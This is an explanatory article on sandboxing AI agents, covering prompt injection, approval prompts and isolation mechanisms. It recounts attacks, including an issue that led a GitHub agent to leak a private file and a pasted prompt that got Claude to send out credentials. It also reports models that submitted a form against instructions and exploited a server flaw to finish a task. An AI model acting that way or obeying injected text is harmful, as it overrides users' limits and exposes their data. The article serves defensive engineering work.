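# Sandboxing Language-Model Agents and the Limits of What a Sandbox Can Control

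## How an agent acts and what a sandbox does

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. The tools are ordinary programs that run commands, edit files, fetch web pages or send messages. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI run on developers' own machines. Other agents run unattended on servers. In June, for example, the code-hosting service GitHub (2026) opened a public preview of a feature that uses coding agents to sort incoming bug reports, analyse failed builds and update documentation.

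An agent with this much access can do damage, so people often run it in a sandbox, an environment that limits from the outside which files, network hosts and other resources the code running in it can reach. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared five widely used agents and found some form of sandbox in every one. Sandboxing comes from operating systems, where it keeps a faulty or hostile program away from the rest of the machine. It is harder to apply to agents, because an agent's next action depends on text it has only just read.

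### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot itself open a file or post a message. Brooker points out in *Agent Safety is a Box* that running the model does nothing to the outside world and that every effect comes from a tool. A program called the harness connects the model to its tools by sending text to the model and carrying out the model's requests.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one pass through the loop in OpenAI's harness. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. Some tools come with the harness, and others come from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request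 that names a tool and its arguments (for example, the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`). If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the request and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a message with no tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The model's context is the text it reads on each pass, and whatever the tools return is added to it. If a command prints a stranger's web page, the context then contains that page alongside the user's request and the standing instructions.

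### The triage agent

The triage agent is a coding agent that a software company runs on GitHub. The company has one public repository and several private ones. When someone opens an issue (a bug report or a request, which outsiders can file on the public repository), the harness starts the agent and instructs it to find the cause and respond. The agent's five tools let it read issues, read files in any of the company's repositories, run shell commands, post comments on issues, and open pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a maintainer must accept. It holds two credentials, a GitHub token that permits all this reading and posting and a key for the model provider's service. It can access the issues, all the source code, and every file on the machine where its commands run. Nothing limits the agent at first. The harness, the tools and the shell commands share one virtual machine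 with open internet access, and both credentials are stored in environment variables that any process on the machine can read.

This starting point is close to a real default. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes GitHub Actions, the automation service that runs GitHub's own agents, as a single trust domain, where all processes in the virtual machine can read the tokens and keys stored in environment variables and configuration files. That arrangement suits fixed scripts, which do the same thing on every run. GitHub judged it too permissive for agents and added containers, a firewall and a staging area for the agent's writes, none of which the triage agent has at the start.

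### Where to intervene

The model only makes requests, which other software acts on, so the company can intervene when the model makes a request or when code runs. The harness or a gateway can refuse a tool call before anything happens. A gateway is a checkpoint outside the agent through which its tool calls or network requests must pass. In Brooker's example, a customer-service agent's gateway permits a refund only if the amount is below 500, regardless of what the model has read. To control running code, the company puts it in a sandbox, which limits what the code can reach.

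The triage agent needs both rules on its requests and a sandbox. A rule can check the command that starts the test suite, but not the code the tests then run, which may be thousands of lines long and include files downloaded a minute earlier. A sandbox limits what that code can do, wherever it came from. An agent can also get around a rule on one tool by using another. Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI and found that the access checks were in individual tools, so a file write blocked by the file tool succeeded through the shell.

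An agent that "runs in a sandbox" may still have tools that run outside it. For example, the triage agent's comment tool sends a request to GitHub's servers, and if that tool runs outside the sandbox, limits on the shell do not affect it. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) says such an environment should give each executing component a restricted view of the file system, bounded network access, controlled environment variables, and no credentials unless someone grants them explicitly. Several mechanisms can enforce these limits, from operating-system restrictions on a single process to a full virtual machine. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) notes that, besides providing security,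 a controlled boundary makes runs reproducible, which helps people diagnose failures and roll them back.

Engineers use "blast radius" to mean the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could cause. Better training has made failures less likely, but the possible damage has grown as companies give agents more access. Sandboxes limit that damage. In its starting state, the triage agent could publish every private repository, send both credentials to a stranger, and flood the public repository with comments and pull requests. Most of the access that makes this possible isn't needed to answer bug reports, so the company can remove it without making the agent less useful.

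### What makes a limit hold

A reference monitor is a check between a program and everything the program might read or change. Since the 1970s, security engineers have required it to meet three conditions. Every access must pass through it, the program must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

Li and colleagues applied these conditions to agents and concluded that rules written in the prompt meet none of them. Suppose the company's standing instructions tell the triage agent never to publish private code. Nothing forces the model's output to follow that instruction, later text can override it, and nobody can test a model on every possible input. The instruction may still make a leak less likely, since models follow their instructions most of the time, but it doesn't make one impossible.

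A gateway can meet the conditions if it holds the GitHub token itself, so that the agent has no other route to the private repositories, and runs where the agent's shell commands cannot alter it. The starting set-up meets neither requirement, because a shell command can read the token and could rewrite the harness. Real systems have similar weaknesses. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source assistants in the style of OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose agent, and found that all four enforced file-access rules and processed incoming text at the same privilege level.

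The trusted computing base of a security guarantee is all the code that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, extends the term to hardware and firmware. For example, the company may want to guarantee that the triage agent's shell commands cannot reach the internet. If it enforces this with a container and a firewall, the trusted computing base includes the operating-system kernel, the container software, the firewall and their configuration, but not the model or any code the model writes. If the company relies on an instruction in the prompt, the model becomes part of the trusted computing base, and the guarantee holds only if the model follows the instruction every time.

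The maturity of the code in the trusted computing base matters as well as its size. Anthropic reports that in its own products the standard components, such as the hypervisors that run virtual machines, were dependable, and that the part that failed was a network proxy its engineers had written themselves. New code deserves the closest review because it has not yet survived years of attack, as mature code has.

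### Prompt injection

The case for keeping the model out of the trusted computing base rests largely on prompt injection, in which text that reaches the model as data, or as a request that a user pastes in, makes it serve an attacker. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) explains the mechanism with a bug-fixing agent much like the triage agent. The developer writes a prompt $p$ telling the model to inspect a bug report and fix the problem. The report is the data $d$. The harness concatenates the two, and the model computes $F(p \,\|\, d)$, a function of one continuous string. Any instructions that the report's author put in $d$ therefore reach the model in the same form as the developer's own.

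Programmers have largely fixed a similar flaw in older software, called SQL injection. In this attack, someone types database commands into a field meant for a name or an address, and a poorly written program passes them to the database as commands. The fix is to send commands and values separately, so that the database never executes a value. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that this kind of fix can't be applied to language models, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a single sequence, with no separation between commands and values.

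Harnesses try to mark which instructions in a prompt take priority. Codex, for instance, gives each item in the prompt a role, and a system or developer message has priority over a user's. But the model processes the role labels along with everything else, and following them is a learned tendency. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practices that do not create a hard security boundary.

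*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proved that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that process instructions and data through shared representations without an enforced separation. The proof has three parts. Such a model cannot reliably identify where text came from. The attention mechanism brings untrusted text into the same computation that steers the model's behaviour. And finite training cannot cover the unlimited ways to phrase an instruction. The theorem does not rule out future designs with separate channels for instructions and data, and it does not estimate how often attacks on current models succeed.

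Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark of attacks against agents, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, succeeded only about 0.1% of the time. The reported rate rose to 5–6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted to the results. The higher figure is a better guide to the triage agent's risk because an outsider can keep opening issues.

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into misusing its privileges. David C regards language models as inherently confusable. He therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker may be able to use every tool the model can call, and to constrain the system's actions with safeguards that do not depend on a model.

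### Three sources of harm

Attackers are only one reason to contain an agent. Anthropic sorts the risks by whether the harm starts with the user, the model, or someone outside.

A user may be malicious or careless. A company employee might tell the triage agent to skip a check that keeps failing, or to run a clean-up command whose effect they do not understand.

The model may also do harm that nobody asked for. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed cases of this from its own tests and internal use. It described most of them as persistence, meaning that the model worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes two cases that involved no attacker. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of an online form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another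 confirmation page. Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server, and used it to run commands there and finish its calculation. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. The company thinks the risk remains with more capable models because they make fewer plain mistakes but find more ways around a restriction.

Outside attackers work through what the agent reads or through ordinary flaws in the software around it. In July 2026, Levi's *GitLost* reported a case very similar to that of the triage agent. Levi's team at the security company Noma tested a GitHub workflow whose agent read the title and body of issues, could post comments, and had read access to an organisation's public and private repositories. Acting as outsiders, the researchers wrote an issue that led the agent to post the contents of a file from a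 private repository as a public comment. GitHub's guardrails against this did not prevent it.

Some incidents have more than one source. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work, and the employee pasted it into Claude Code. One of the steps in the prompt was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the transfer in 24 of 25 runs. Because the attacker's instructions arrived as the user's own request, a filter that looks for hostile text in web pages or issues would have had nothing to examine.

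Defences differ in which of these sources they cover. A detector for injected text does not help when the model misjudges a form or an employee gives a bad order. Limits on what the agent can reach apply whatever the source. For example, credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it. GitHub designed its agent workflows assuming that an agent will try to read and write what it should not, communicate over unintended channels, and abuse legitimate ones. Limits on reach work well against the first two, but abuse of legitimate channels is harder to prevent because the agent needs those channels for its work. In the GitLost case, the agent leaked a private file through the comment tool it used to answer bug reports.

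## Deciding to sandbox instead of relying on approval prompts

Coding agents first relied on their users to stop harmful actions. The harness paused before a risky step, showed the user the model's request, and carried it out only if the user agreed. At launch, Claude Code read files freely but asked before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Anthropic thought this was workable because most users were developers, who can read a shell command and already install untrusted packages several times a week. In January 2026, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* still described manual approval as the most common way to manage the risk of prompt injection in coding agents.

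The triage agent can't rely on approval prompts, because it starts whenever a stranger files an issue and nobody may be watching. The company would have to either let the agent wait for an approver or approve everything in advance. A user at the keyboard can answer prompts, but the prompts protect that user less than they appear to.

### How well people review prompts

Users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data. This rate doesn't measure how many of the approved actions were harmful, and even a careful user would approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless. A better measure of how well users review prompts would be the share of harmful requests they refuse.

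Anthropic worried more that users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. This approval fatigue appeared within weeks of the launch. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them had apparently stopped checking individual steps and were watching the whole run instead, which works only if they notice when the agent goes wrong.

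*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, found that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving rather than growing trust. Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI let a user extend an approval to a whole session or longer, so a tired user can grant lasting permission just to stop the prompts.

Even an attentive user can't properly judge some approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, often by switching prompts off. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run `python3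 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Public reports can't show how often agents cause harm, since people rarely report uneventful sessions, but they show how review fails. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in products showed only a raw command on one line, the least informative of the formats it compared.

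Understanding that line also takes expertise. Anthropic's Claude Cowork is an agent for general office work, and many of its users could not judge whether a command that finds and deletes temporary files is safe. Anthropic therefore ran Cowork's commands inside a virtual machine, whose limits do not depend on the user's judgement.

A prompt also can't protect against anything that happens before it appears. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws of this kind in Claude Code. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, before prompting the user to trust the folder, and those settings could specify a command to run. A developer who opened a stranger's project to review it could run the stranger's code without agreeing to anything. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait to read project settings until the user accepts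 the prompt.

### What the 84% figure measures

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) announced an operating-system sandbox for Claude Code that let shell commands write only inside the project folder and connect only to approved domains. Commands that stayed within these limits could run without a prompt, and Claude Code asked the user only about requests to go beyond them. In Anthropic's internal use, permission prompts fell by 84%.

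A developer who would have seen 100 prompts now sees 16. The other 84 actions run without anyone reviewing them first. The 84% figure measures the drop in prompts among Anthropic's own staff. It does not compare harmful actions before and after the change, so it cannot show whether harm fell.

Whether the developer is safer depends partly on which 16 questions remain. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated agents that can, among other things, make payments. It assumed that each prompt in a ten-task session makes the user more likely to approve the next one. When the simulated system asked only about amounts and new payees, the attack success rate per session was 0.31, and 0.25 of that came from actions the system allowed without asking. The ranking of policies changed with the assumed level of fatigue, so these numbers are not forecasts, but they illustrate how a system can ask fewer questions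 but ask about the wrong things.

A sandbox has an advantage over simply showing fewer approval prompts, because its limits also apply to commands that nobody reviews and, as NVIDIA notes, to any programs those commands launch. If an agent installs a package containing hostile code, the code can damage the project folder, but it cannot write to the rest of the machine or send data to an unapproved domain.

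An agent can still do serious damage inside a sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents deleting project files they had permission to write and leaking credentials that users had shared with the sandbox. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, several participants described agents that stayed within the permitted workspace but did more than anyone had asked.

Limits that are too tight can bring approval fatigue back. In 41 of the 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues found a sandbox that did not fit the work, for example because it blocked test suites, project builds or access to a graphics processor. Harnesses then offered to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers led some users to turn the sandbox off entirely. The company should therefore find out what the triage agent's test suite needs before it sets the limits.

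### When the user's request is the attack

In Anthropic's internal exercise of February 2026, described earlier, neither the model nor the user suspected anything. The pasted prompt hid instructions to steal the employee's cloud credentials among ordinary set-up steps, and Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of 25 runs. This rate comes from one carefully written prompt, so it does not show how often phishing works in general.

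Claude had little reason to object in the exercise, because the transfer was part of the user's own request. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences judge actions against what the user wants. If the user asks for a bug fix and a web page tells the agent to send away credentials, the model or a classifier can notice the mismatch. Here there was no mismatch, and Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have followed the same instructions. Training a model to follow its user more faithfully would not have helped. A model could refuse to send credentials anywhere, but developers sometimes have good reasons to send them, such as setting up a new server.

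An approval prompt would have left the decision to the employee who had just been deceived. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack. A file rule could have blocked access to the credentials, and a network rule could have blocked the transfer regardless of its purpose.

But turning on a sandbox might not have been enough. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets shell commands read files outside the project. According to Anthropic's documentation, it prompts the user the first time a command needs a new domain, and the employee could have approved the attacker's domain as readily as the original request. To stop this attack reliably, an administrator has to block access to the credentials or prevent users from adding to the list of permitted domains.

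### Which products use a sandbox by default

Several large vendors added sandboxes to their agent products within a year. Anthropic added one to Claude Code in October 2025 as a research preview, and it released the underlying software as open source. In April 2026, OpenAI built sandboxed execution into its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution*, developers can supply their own sandbox or choose one of seven outside providers. GitLab, a code-hosting service, adopted Anthropic's open-source software for agents that run on its servers.

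Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers, which let developers specify what an agent may access and have Windows enforce those limits. GitHub's Copilot CLI already used them to confine the code it generates. Microsoft released the containers as an early preview for developers to build into their products, so running an agent on Windows does not by itself confine it.

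An agent can have a sandbox available without running in it. The table lists the defaults for agents on a user's own machine and for GitLab's hosted agents.

| Product | Sandbox by default | If the sandbox blocks a command or cannot start | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | On, with no network access | The user can approve a command that goes beyond the limits | OpenAI |
| Cursor | On | The user can approve a rerun outside the sandbox | Zhong and colleagues |
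| GitLab hosted agents | On with GitLab's standard software image | If it cannot start, the agent runs without it and the log shows a warning | GitLab |
| Claude Code | Off | If it cannot start, commands run without it | Anthropic |
| Gemini CLI | Off | | Zhong and colleagues |
| VS Code Copilot | Off | | Zhong and colleagues |
| OpenCode | None available | | Zhong and colleagues |

Codex has the strictest local default in this group. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that confines writes to the workspace and turns off the network. Codex needs approval to exceed those limits. One command-line flag removes both the sandbox and the approvals, and OpenAI recommends against using it. OpenAI's own staff have less freedom, because the internal configuration given in *Running Codex safely* permits only the two sandboxed modes.

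What an agent does when its sandbox is unavailable matters as much as its default settings. A company may believe its agents are contained when a missing package has left them running without a sandbox. Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox on Windows, unless the user starts it inside the Linux environment that Windows provides. Both Anthropic and GitLab offer a setting that stops the agent when the sandbox is unavailable, and a company that depends on the sandbox should turn it on. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* warns that this setting has a gap because it checks for the sandbox program by name, and a project that supplies its own software image controls which program has that name.

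Wider surveys also show that isolation varies across agent software. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that 17% of the systems it studied ran directly on the host with no isolation, while 31% used containers and 7% used WebAssembly, a format for running code with restricted capabilities. For *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven coding agents. The simplest, Mini-SWE-Agent, had no safety controls except limits on cost and number of steps, whereas Codex combined policy rules and a model that reviews approvals with an operating-system sandbox on three platforms. Li and colleagues found that all five agents they compared had some form of sandbox. Sandboxes are now a standard feature of leading coding agents, but many users still have to turn them on.

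### What governments recommend

Government agencies recommend isolation alongside human approval. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre. The six included the US agency CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The guidance advises organisations to isolate agents where possible and to give them more access and autonomy in stages. It mentions sandboxing as one way to restrict what agents can do in the early stages and to test them before production.

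The agencies keep human approval for actions that have a large effect or are hard to reverse, such as making network connections or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Limiting approval to these actions is compatible with the evidence on fatigue, because someone who receives a few important requests is more likely to read them than someone who receives hundreds.

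Under the guidance, organisations should also use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to sensitive data. The triage agent would not comply in its starting state, because it can read every private repository.

The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it recommended robust sandboxes for higher-risk agents, with network access denied by default where possible, and advised organisations not to rely only on safeguards built into a model or an agent framework. It also warned that agents may find weaknesses in the sandbox itself.

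### Agents that call only a few services

Some agents may not need a sandbox. Octopus Deploy, which sells software-deployment tools, argued in July 2026 that the term "sandbox" means little for agents that a company hosts for a specific task. It accepts that agents on a developer's machine benefit from sandboxing, because they have broad access to files, commands and networks. But it says a hosted agent acts only through tools that are ordinary web services, which companies already know how to secure.

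This is largely right for an agent that runs no code. For example, a customer-service agent that can only look up an order and issue a refund has no shell for a sandbox to confine. The useful limits are on the services themselves, such as the refund cap in Brooker's example and a check that the order belongs to the customer.

Reviewing those services once is not enough, though. Anthropic notes that a company can inspect a locally installed tool and pin its version, but the operator of a remote tool can change it at any time after the review. A sandbox around the agent would not detect such a change. It could stop the agent's machine from connecting elsewhere, but the remote service would still receive whatever the agent sends it. Continued review and narrow permissions offer more protection.

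The joint guidance describes attacks on two hypothetical agents. In the first, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's excessive privileges to change contracts and approve payments. A sandbox would do little here because each step uses access that the company granted, and the remedy is to grant less. In the second, an attacker compromises a scheduling component in a customer-support system and moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Isolating the agents from each other would help because it could stop the attacker from spreading. Even a hosted agent built from web services can therefore need isolation if its components share an environment with more sensitive ones.

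You also can't reliably tell whether an agent runs code from where it is hosted. GitLab's agents run on servers and do specific jobs, yet they execute commands and handle files. OpenAI recommends a sandbox when an agent needs to work with files, run commands or do similar tasks, which is a better criterion and one that Octopus Deploy itself quotes. By that criterion, the triage agent needs a sandbox for the tests and scripts it runs, even though it is hosted and has a narrow job. Its comment tool is an ordinary web service and needs separate limits.

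## Choosing the isolation mechanism and what runs inside it

The company must choose a mechanism to separate the triage agent's tests and scripts from the machine, and decide whether to run the whole agent inside the sandbox or only the commands it issues.

Most isolation mechanisms differ in how they treat the kernel, the core of an operating system. A program can open a file, start another program or use the network only through a request to the kernel, called a system call. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) divides isolation mechanisms into those that share the host's kernel, those that give each workload its own kernel, and those that enforce limits in a language runtime. Hostile code that exploits a flaw in a shared kernel can take over the host machine, whereas the same exploit in a workload's own kernel gives it control of only a virtual machine, and it needs another flaw to get out.

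### Rules on a process

The lightest mechanism runs the program directly on the host, where the kernel blocks some of the program's system calls. On macOS, Claude Code and Codex use Seatbelt, which applies a written profile of what a process may do.

Sandbox tools on Linux combine several kernel features. Namespaces give a process its own view of the file system, the network and the list of running programs, so it cannot reach anything outside that view. Claude Code uses bubblewrap, a small tool that starts programs in new namespaces. Landlock restricts which files a process can read or write and which network ports it can connect to, and it needs no administrator rights. Seccomp blocks types of system call that a program does not need.

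*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for agents that combines Landlock and seccomp. Some rules are known before the program starts, such as which folders it may write to, and these the kernel enforces without help. When a decision depends on what the program does, such as which address it tries to contact, the kernel pauses the system call while a supervisor process outside the sandbox decides. If the supervisor approves a connection, it makes the connection itself, using its own copy of the address, so that the program can't change the address after the check.

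Code in a process sandbox still shares the host's kernel, its installed software and every file the rules permit. Wang and Zheng say Sandlock is not meant to stop attacks that exploit kernel flaws, and they recommend microVMs when tenants may attack each other. Their tests confirmed that ten simple rules worked as written but did not include a determined attempt to break out.

It is hard to say exactly how much weaker a process sandbox is than a virtual machine. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but does not rank Seatbelt against them. A process sandboxed with Seatbelt shares the host's kernel, but Seatbelt also enforces a detailed policy in the kernel, so the comparison depends on the attack.

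### Containers and gVisor

A container packages a program with the files it needs and runs it in its own namespaces, which make its environment look like a separate machine. Control groups, another kernel feature, limit its memory and processor time, and seccomp usually filters its system calls. The program's processes still run on the host's kernel, so a kernel bug that affects one container affects every container on that host, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) explains.

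In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Moore and Zenla (2025) examined seven container escapes from 2022 to 2024 and concluded that Edera, which gives each container its own kernel, would have contained all seven. They work for the company that makes Edera, and they chose the cases. But their explanation, that code which takes over its own kernel must still get from there to the host's kernel, applies to virtual machines in general.

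Google's gVisor runs a second kernel, as an ordinary program, between a container and the host. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles them, calling the host's kernel when necessary. Hostile code must therefore get through gVisor before it can attack most of the host kernel. The extra step slows programs that make many system calls. *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (2024) describes high overheads for system calls and slower input and output.

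A gVisor container still depends on the host's kernel. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one memory-intensive program and added a competing program every ten minutes until there were seven. The first program slowed down in ordinary containers and in gVisor as the programs competed for the same memory locks in the host kernel. It did not slow down in Firecracker microVMs, because each microVM obtained its memory from the host early on and then managed it with its own kernel. The experiment measured slowdowns and did not test for break-ins.

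### MicroVMs and full virtual machines

A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. A hypervisor, usually with help from the processor, keeps the virtual machine's memory separate from the host's. Code inside the virtual machine can reach the host only through the hypervisor, the simulated devices and any channels the operator adds, such as a shared folder.

A microVM leaves out most of the devices that a full virtual machine simulates. Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud services, offers one type of network device and one type of disk. A full virtual machine simulates more of a computer, so it can run more kinds of software, including a complete desktop system. It doesn't necessarily isolate code better than a microVM, since both have their own kernel and the full machine exposes more device code to attack.

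The host kernel remains in Firecracker's trusted computing base because, as Moore and Zenla point out, Firecracker relies on KVM, a hypervisor built into Linux. But code in the microVM cannot make system calls to the host directly, so it can reach much less of the host kernel than code in a container can. The Firecracker process itself also runs in a restricted environment with seccomp filters (Jain, 2020, *Study of Firecracker MicroVM*), so an attacker who breaks out of the microVM into that process is still in a sandbox.

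Where a virtual machine enforces its limits also matters. According to Anthropic, Claude Cowork's virtual machine has six isolation mechanisms. An agent that gained full control of the guest could disable the four that operate inside it, but not the two that operate outside the guest kernel.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly code runs inside a runtime that gives each program its own block of memory and only the functions the host provides. The runtime enforces this boundary in software and shares a process and a kernel with the program, so the isolation depends on the runtime being correct.

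*Efficiency in the Serverless Cloud Paradigm* (2021) lists low memory use and a short start-up time as WebAssembly's advantages, and limited support for languages and libraries as its main drawback. This drawback matters for coding agents, which run whatever tools a project uses. Of the 22 agent sandboxes Prasakis compared, only Capsule used WebAssembly.

*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes a way around the drawback. One of Willison's prototypes uses a WebAssembly program to emulate a PC running Linux with its usual tools. Emulating a processor is slower than using the real one, but the user needs only Node.js, a common program for running JavaScript, to start the prototype.

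### Start-up and running costs

Moore and Zenla measured several mechanisms on one server. The times in the table run from the start of the sandbox until the container inside is ready, with the container's files already on the machine. Kata Containers runs each container in a lightweight virtual machine.

| System | Start-up time | Processor test (higher is faster) |
|---|---|---|
| Docker container | 0.57 s | 368 |
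| gVisor | 0.68 s | 367 |
| Kata Containers | 1.9 s | 367 |
| Firecracker | 2.4 s | 184 |

The processor test searched for prime numbers, which takes few system calls, and three of the systems performed almost identically. Firecracker scored low, which Moore and Zenla attribute to poor use of its four assigned processors in their set-up. In a web-server test, which makes many system calls, Docker took 15 ms and gVisor took 220 ms. A test suite that mostly calculates should therefore run well in gVisor, but one that opens thousands of small files may not.

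Published start-up times for Firecracker vary widely because they include different steps. Jain gives the project's own figures of 125 ms to reach application code and less than 5 MB of extra memory. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) measured 700–1,300 ms when production software started the microVM, partly because that software also attached a disk with the container's files. The 2.4 seconds in the table also includes starting the container, so it is the best guide for a company that wants to run ordinary containers in microVMs.

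Process sandboxes start much faster than containers. Wang and Zheng found that a simple command took about 6 ms in Sandlock, a process sandbox, and about 44 times as long in a new Docker container. An agent that runs 100 commands, each in a new sandbox, would take 0.6 seconds with Sandlock and about 26 seconds with Docker. An operator can avoid most of the difference by keeping one container or microVM running for the whole task.

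Installing software often takes longer than starting the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container that needed three large Python packages when none of its files were already on the machine. It took 17.4 seconds to be ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the packages. Restoring a snapshot of a sandbox's memory, saved with one of the packages already loaded, took 0.29–0.42 seconds.

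Snapshots help most when the operator knows what the agent will need. In 31% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues studied, the agent imported new packages after its first step. The triage agent is easier to prepare for, because it usually runs the same test suite.

Many agents spend more time waiting for the model than the sandbox adds. *Airlock* (2026) compared a more strongly isolated design with NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, in a single virtual machine. The stronger design increased local work time by 33%, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds per task. Total time rose by only 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, because model calls made up more than 70% of it. An extra second or two at start-up is therefore a poor reason to choose weaker isolation for an agent that works for several minutes.

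Hardware support can be a bigger obstacle. Most cloud servers are already virtual machines, and Firecracker can run inside one only if the provider supports nested virtualisation, and not all providers do. The alternative is to rent a whole physical server. Moore and Zenla put the price at more than $4 an hour on Amazon's cloud, compared with less than one cent for the smallest virtual server. Docker and gVisor don't need nested virtualisation.

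### The whole agent or only its commands

The documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, distinguishes running an entire agent inside a sandbox from giving the agent a sandbox to use. Strands takes the second approach, in which the harness stays on the developer's infrastructure and sends only commands and file operations to the sandbox. Developers have to supply the sandbox, because by default the tools run directly on the host with all of the agent's permissions.

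If the whole agent runs inside the sandbox, the sandbox confines the harness and local tools as well as the commands. But the harness needs access to the model, so the operator must either put a credential in the sandbox or have something outside add it to the harness's requests. Hostile code that the agent runs may also be able to alter the harness.

If only the agent's commands run inside the sandbox, credentials and the agent's records can stay out of the commands' reach. OpenAI's Agents SDK works this way. Help Net Security reports that if a container fails, the SDK can restore the agent's state in a new one and continue from the last checkpoint. But the harness and any tools outside the sandbox keep whatever access the operator gives them, so a flaw in the harness can expose the host.

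Anthropic has used three designs, each for a different kind of user. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts only for the session. The code cannot access the user's computer, so the sandbox is mainly needed to protect Anthropic's infrastructure and isolate customers from one another. This design also prevents the agent from using the user's files directly or keeping a workspace between sessions.

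Claude Code runs on the user's machine and confines its commands with an operating-system sandbox. A process with the user's privileges runs outside the sandbox and controls whether each command is sandboxed. A persuasive injected prompt or a careless approval can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox. Anthropic provides a setting that prevents commands that fail in the sandbox from being rerun outside it.

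Claude Cowork uses a full virtual machine on the user's computer, and its agent loop originally ran inside that machine. No process outside could grant an exception, so neither an injected prompt nor a tired user could switch off the limits for one command. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and left code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help the user fix the problem.

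Anthropic judged the effect on security to be minimal, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the agent's code can use. That is reasonable for the agent's code, but the harness now runs on the host, where a flaw in it could do more damage than before.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They had been hard to audit there and could break when it was updated, and some needed to work with other programs on the host. Cowork now treats them like any other software a user installs, so the virtual machine does not limit what they do.

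Separating the model's loop from the place where its code runs has become common. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a shared direction in industry and research. Developers disagree more about whether that code should run in the user's own environment or a separate one.

### The user's environment or a separate one

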